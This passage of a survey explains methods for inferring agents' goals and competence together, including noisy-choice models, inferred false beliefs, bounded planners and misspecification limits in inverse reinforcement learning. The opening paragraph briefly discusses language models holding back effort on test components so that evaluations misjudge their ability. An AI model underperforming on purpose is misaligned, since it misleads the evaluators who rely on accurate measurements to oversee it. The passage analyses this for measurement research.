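The scores still depend on assumptions about ability and effort. If a model also holds back effort on the separate parts, the test underestimates its abilities and its score is too high. Knowing how to combine the parts is an ability too, although the transcripts suggest that the models nearly always had the right approach. Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. If developers trained a model to finish quickly, it may be pursuing that goal competently when it stops measuring early.

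In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish false beliefs from a lack of purpose by examining a language model's internals. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on maps written as text. Its moves were optimal less often on larger grids and grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a map made no significant difference.

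Arghal and colleagues also placed a key on some maps. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model succeeded every time. When there was no door, so the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

To find out how the model represented a map, they trained a small neural network to predict the content of each square from the model's internal activations. The network was right for about 70% of squares. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions, but was poor at locating walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real map were optimal on the decoded one. This suggests that many of the model's errors come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue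 the goal.

The evidence is suggestive at best. Some of these moves would match by chance, because there are only four possible moves and even a wrong map recommends at least one of them. Overall, the model's moves were optimal less often on the decoded map than on the real one. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred position to a single square, and the match improved when they allowed several candidate positions. They also replaced the model's activations with those from a map where the model or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in all layers at once, so it is unclear whether the model uses the map they decoded.

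## Estimating goals and competence together in practice

An agent that follows an inaccurate map fails differently from one that reads the map correctly but moves carelessly. Practical methods of goal inference use such differences. The observer assumes one kind of error, with a few adjustable numbers for its severity, and a limited set of possible goals, instead of considering every computable agent. He then looks for the goal and numbers that make the recorded actions most probable. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorems don't rule this out, because the observer has assumed the form of the planner.

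### Noisy choice

The most common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, the noisy choice rule in which a higher β means fewer mistakes. It makes the probability of action a in state s proportional to

exp(β · Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the action's expected return if the agent acts optimally afterwards. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, whereas the error rate in *Agents and Devices* treats all wrong actions alike.

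If the observer knows the rewards, β is a competence score. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the right one is worth one point more than the wrong one. Someone who is right 50% of the time has a β of 0, someone who is right 80% of the time has a β of 1.39, and someone who is right 95% of the time has a β of 2.94.

If he doesn't know the rewards, he can't determine β from a choice like this. Let Δ be the difference in value between two actions, and p the probability that the agent takes the better one. Then

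p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·Δ)), so β·Δ = ln(p / (1 − p))

If a woman chooses tea over water 80% of the time, then β·Δ is 1.39, where β measures how carefully she chooses and Δ is how much more she values tea. Δ is 1.39 if β is 1, 0.69 if β is 2, and 2.77 if β is 0.5. Her choices could therefore reflect a strong preference and careless choosing, or a weak preference and careful choosing.

As long as β is positive, an observer who assumes the wrong value still infers the direction of her preference correctly but misjudges its strength. The error matters when he compares her preference with something else. Suppose her true β is 2, and fetching tea lowers a helper's utility by 1 on the same scale. Tea is not worth the trip, but a helper who assumes a β of 1 will overestimate her preference and think it is.

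The observer makes a larger error if her care varies and he assumes that it doesn't. Suppose that tea is worth 0.5 more to her than water, and coffee is worth 1 more. In the morning she is alert, with a β of 4, and takes tea over water 88% of the time. In the evening she is tired, with a β of 1, and takes coffee over water 73% of the time. An observer who assumes a β of 1 throughout infers that tea is worth 2 more than water and coffee 1 more. If he can bring her only one drink, he will bring tea, although she prefers coffee.

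### False beliefs about how the world works

Some people act carefully on a wrong idea of what their actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, keep the noisy choice rule but calculate the value of each action from the agent's beliefs:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)), with Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)]

Here the next state s′ comes from the agent's internal model of the world, T, rather than the world itself. V(s′) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s′, a′)) over all actions a′. The scale of the rewards takes the place of a separate β.

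The observer first watches the agent perform tasks with known rewards and looks for the T that makes its actions most probable. He then uses this T to infer what the agent wants in new tasks. The first step requires more than one known task. A person trying to reach a certain square could sensibly make any sequence of moves if he believed that every move led straight there. With several targets, the same beliefs have to explain the moves towards all of them. Reddy and colleagues can also restrict T to outcomes that some action could really produce.

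They tested this with simulated users on a 7 by 7 grid. The users were wrong about what the four movement buttons did, so one who pressed "left" might move down. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumed that the users understood the buttons, failed to learn their rewards. The same algorithm recovered accurate rewards once it used the estimated beliefs. A third method estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time, without tasks whose rewards were known. It did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's results.

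In a second experiment, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Reddy and colleagues compared 100 random settings of the game's physics to find those under which the players' moves would have made the most sense. The best explanation was that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did.

They then used this estimate to help the players. Whenever a player pressed a key, a program worked out where the player expected the craft to go and fired the thrusters that would take it there. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. With help, they landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

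The players improved even though the program did not know which of the nine landing sites they were aiming for. This suggests that the estimated beliefs captured something real about the players, though perhaps not their beliefs. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would make the game easier for anyone with slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues mention that people may know the true physics and still plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to calculate.

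### Goals from failed plans

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) assume that the agent understands the world but does not plan far enough ahead. The agent searches for a plan until it has examined a certain number of states, then carries out the most promising partial plan it has found. When that plan ends, or something unexpected happens, it plans again.

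The number of states the agent examines before it stops is random, and two parameters describe its persistence. With the values that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues normally use, the average is 38 states. The search is also noisy. The agent is more likely to explore a state if the number of steps taken to reach it plus the estimated distance to the goal is low.

To infer the goal, the observer sums over the plans that the agent might have made:

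P(goal | record) ∝ P(goal) · Σ P(plans | goal) · P(record | plans)

There are too many possible plans to consider them all, so their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps a sample of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. With each new action, the algorithm extends the plans that have run out and gives less weight to hypotheses that predicted a different action. Ten hypotheses per goal were enough for good results in most of their tests.

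One test environment is a maze with three gems behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then disappears. In one run, the agent wants the blue gem, which lies behind more than one door. It uses the nearest key on the first door without realising that it should have collected two other keys first, so it can never reach the gem. SIPS leaves all three gems as possible goals when the agent takes the key, rules out the red one when the agent walks past its door, and infers that the goal is the blue one when the agent unlocks the first door to that gem. A method that assumed good planning would have trouble inferring the goal from these actions, because unlocking that door was a mistake for an agent that wanted the blue gem.

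Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed eight people ten runs from this maze, six of them clumsy or failed, and asked which gem the agent wanted. The people's answers correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of a method that assumed Boltzmann rationality. When the agent turned back to fetch a second key in one run, the people and SIPS revised their estimates of its goal, but the Boltzmann method did not, because it treats undoing an earlier step as a fairly likely accident.

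A larger test covered four environments and included both optimal and clumsy runs. The table lists how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the run. The last column shows a version of the Boltzmann method that was given all the runs in advance and could focus its calculations on the states that occurred in them.

| Environment | Possible goals | SIPS | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with advance access |
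|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi delivering a passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Maze with keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary Boltzmann method did no better than guessing in two of the environments, mainly because it has to solve the whole problem for every possible goal and ran out of computation. With advance access, the Boltzmann method found the right goal more often than SIPS in every environment, by between 5 and 19 percentage points. SIPS's main advantage in this test is therefore its much lower need for computation, rather than a more accurate model of error. In the maze, SIPS also recognised goals earlier. After a quarter of the run it was right 74% of the time, compared with 44% for the Boltzmann method with advance access.

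The clumsy runs came from the same planning model that SIPS assumes, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested it on agents that planned differently. When the block-stacking agent judged its progress by a much cruder rule than SIPS assumed, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. When the maze agent had a better sense of distance than SIPS assumed, accuracy rose from 73% to 90%, because more competent behaviour reveals more about the goal. On runs by five people, SIPS was right 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks.

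### An inferred computation budget

SIPS infers goals, but in these tests the observer chose the persistence parameters beforehand. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer the agent's budget as well. In their motivating example, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to the orange star when both are easy to reach. If the path to the orange star is just as short but harder to find, the agent goes to the blue one. Boltzmann rationality cannot explain the difference, because it makes an action's probability depend on the action's value and not on how hard that value is to work out.

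They assume that the agent draws a budget b before each choice and then plans until the budget runs out. The observer sees only the action, so he averages over the possible budgets:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b | agent) · P(a | s, R, b)

He adjusts both the reward function R and the agent's distribution of budgets until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. Repeating the planning for every budget b would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use planning methods that can stop at any point and still give an answer. A search 20 steps deep produces the results for all smaller depths along the way, so testing 20 budgets takes no longer than testing the largest.

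Their first test used simulated agents in a maze with five exits of different value. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method recovered these depths almost perfectly, while a Boltzmann model found no significant differences between the agents. The method also predicted 44% of the agents' moves in new positions, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that assumed a depth of 20 for everyone. Both alternatives did worse than guessing among the four directions at random, which would be right about 25% of the time, so beating them is less impressive than it seems. Jacob and colleagues attribute the method's remaining errors to the inferred values of the exits. The method therefore estimated the agents' competence better than their goals, even though the agents followed exactly the planner it assumed.

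The other tests used records of human behaviour. One was a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. A speaker with a budget of zero names the colour as if it were alone, while one with a larger budget considers how the listener will understand the word. The speaker with the larger budget might call a purple patch "blue" if there is another purple patch beside it. The least successful players looked like speakers with a budget of zero, and the better ones looked like a mixture of speakers with zero and larger budgets. Inferring a separate budget for each level of skill hardly improved predictions of which colour the speaker meant. Its accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann model and 83.3% for a budget of zero for everyone. Inferring a separate budget for each level of difficulty instead lowered accuracy to 82.7%.

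In chess, the budget was the number of positions a player examines before moving. Jacob and colleagues assumed that everyone wanted to win and trained a neural network on about 6 million human moves to suggest and evaluate moves. They estimated budgets from about 75,000 further moves. The estimates rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating, and the time allowed for the game. The model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.6% for a fixed budget of 100 positions and 42.1% for the network without search. The budgets are therefore a plausible measure of how much players think, but most of the model's accuracy comes from the network.

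### What the numbers measure

If an agent plans the way the observer assumes, the numbers in this section describe how it performs in one family of tasks, whereas the Legg-Hutter measure covers all computable environments.

β is measured per unit of reward. If an examiner doubles the points for every question, a student who answers exactly as before gets half the β, so values from different tasks are comparable only if the rewards share a scale. A computation budget doesn't have this problem, but it depends on the assumed search. A depth of 20 in the maze and 20 positions in chess have nothing in common except the number. A chess player with a better eye for promising moves than the neural network could play well after examining very few positions, and the observer would overestimate how much she had thought. The budget thus mixes knowledge with effort.

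The estimated beliefs of the Lunar Lander players are not a score, but one could compute a score from them by measuring how far they are from the true physics. A person can plan well with wildly inaccurate beliefs or badly with perfect ones.

*Getting to Know One Another* uses a simpler measure of competence, the probability that an action succeeds when the agent attempts it. In the paper, a robot and a person fill a shopping list that only the person has seen. The person can't pick up a bottle of corrosive cleaner, and the robot can't pick up small sweets. If the person never takes the cleaner, the robot has to consider that she may want it but be unable to get it. It counts her successes and failures with each kind of item, and updates its estimates of her list and her abilities together. She can also point out that she wants an item she can't pick up, since her other actions don't show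 whether she is unable to get it or doesn't want it.

In an experiment with 28 people (24 in the analysis), those who worked with this robot earned significantly more in the last three of five rounds than those whose robot ignored differences in ability (p = 0.002). This may be partly because the robot also had an incentive to teach people about its own limits.

All of these scores require some assumption about the goal. In the chess experiment, a player who loses on purpose would probably look like someone who hardly thinks, no matter how many moves ahead she plans her loss.

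### When the error model is wrong

People do not behave exactly like any of these models. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites evidence of detectable differences between human behaviour and data generated from the standard assumptions. One response is to add known biases to the model by hand, such as hyperbolic discounting or sensitivity to risk. The same paper reports an empirical study in which Chan and colleagues (2021) used many models of error from behavioural psychology. They found that a wrong model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them.

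Another response is to learn people's biases from data. Shah and colleagues (2019) pioneered this approach, learning the agent's way of planning and its reward in separate steps. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification*, they concluded that it has significant practical challenges. The approach could reveal biases nobody has thought of, but the observer still needs a source of information about the goal other than the behaviour he is trying to explain.

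Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove limits on how wrong an observer's model of an agent can be before the observer's conclusions fail. The observer has unlimited data and finds a reward function that would produce the agent's policy if the model were correct. The weaker of two standards requires this reward function to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

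An observer who assumes that the agent is optimal has no guarantee by either standard if the assumption is wrong in any way. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) gives the example of a ship's captain who would most like to reach port A, but the route passes through dangerous waters. He is under mental strain and knows that he may make mistakes, so he sails to port B, where there is more room for error. Nothing in the environment is random, and an optimal captain with his preferences would go to A. Standard IRL therefore rules out his true reward function, however many of his voyages it is given as data.

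Assuming Boltzmann rationality leaves more room for error about how the agent behaves. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who assumes it will correctly identify the optimal policies if the agent takes every action at least occasionally and, in each state, takes the best actions most often. The remaining probability can be distributed in any way. For the observer to rank all policies correctly, the agent must be Boltzmann rational, but the observer can be wrong about β.

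The woman with the drinks satisfies the weaker condition. In both the morning and the evening, she takes the better drink most often, so the observer correctly infers that she should have tea in the morning and coffee in the evening. But her β changes with the time of day, so the stronger result does not apply. The observer would rank "tea in the morning, water in the evening" above "water in the morning, coffee in the evening", although the second is better for her. Neither standard covers the new situation in which he has to choose between tea and coffee for her.

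Agents that make systematic mistakes, such as the man who wants to eat healthily but takes cake every evening, fail even the weaker condition.

Skalse and Abate were more surprised to find that the observer also has to know the agent's discount rate exactly. The reason is potential shaping, which adds reward when an agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Suppose a term in the reward function adds 0.95 × 1,000 for each step that ends in a certain room and subtracts 1,000 for each step that starts there, with a step spent staying in the room counting as both. At a discount rate of 0.95, this term has no effect on which policies are best, so an observer who assumes that rate can't tell whether the reward includes it. If the true rate is 0.94, only 0.94 × 1,000 would cancel out, and the term includes a real bonus of 10 for each step that ends in the room. Replacing 1,000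 with a larger number can make this bonus as large as one likes.

A wrong assumption about how the environment works causes similar problems. A correct assumption can cause them too if the agent believes something else, as the simulated users who misunderstood their buttons did. These results hold for nearly any natural model of behaviour, because they require only that the model's predictions stay the same when a change in reward does not affect the ranking of policies.

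In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct results, but their standards could not measure how close to correct a result was. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they therefore measure the distance between two reward functions. Comparing the numbers directly would be misleading, since doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the ranking of policies. They first remove differences that don't affect the ranking, then scale both reward functions to the same size and take half of the remaining distance. The result is at most 1, and is 0 if both functions rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that, by this measure, very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

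These are worst cases, and an observer with some prior knowledge may avoid them. For example, an observer who prefers simple reward functions has no reason to add a bonus of 1,000 for entering a room. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong discount rate may do no harm if the observer knows that the agent gets a reward for only one particular transition between states, since the rate then doesn't affect which policies are optimal. More generally, if the true reward function probably belongs to some restricted class, and the observer searches within that class, the model of error only has to be good enough to distinguish between the reward functions in it.
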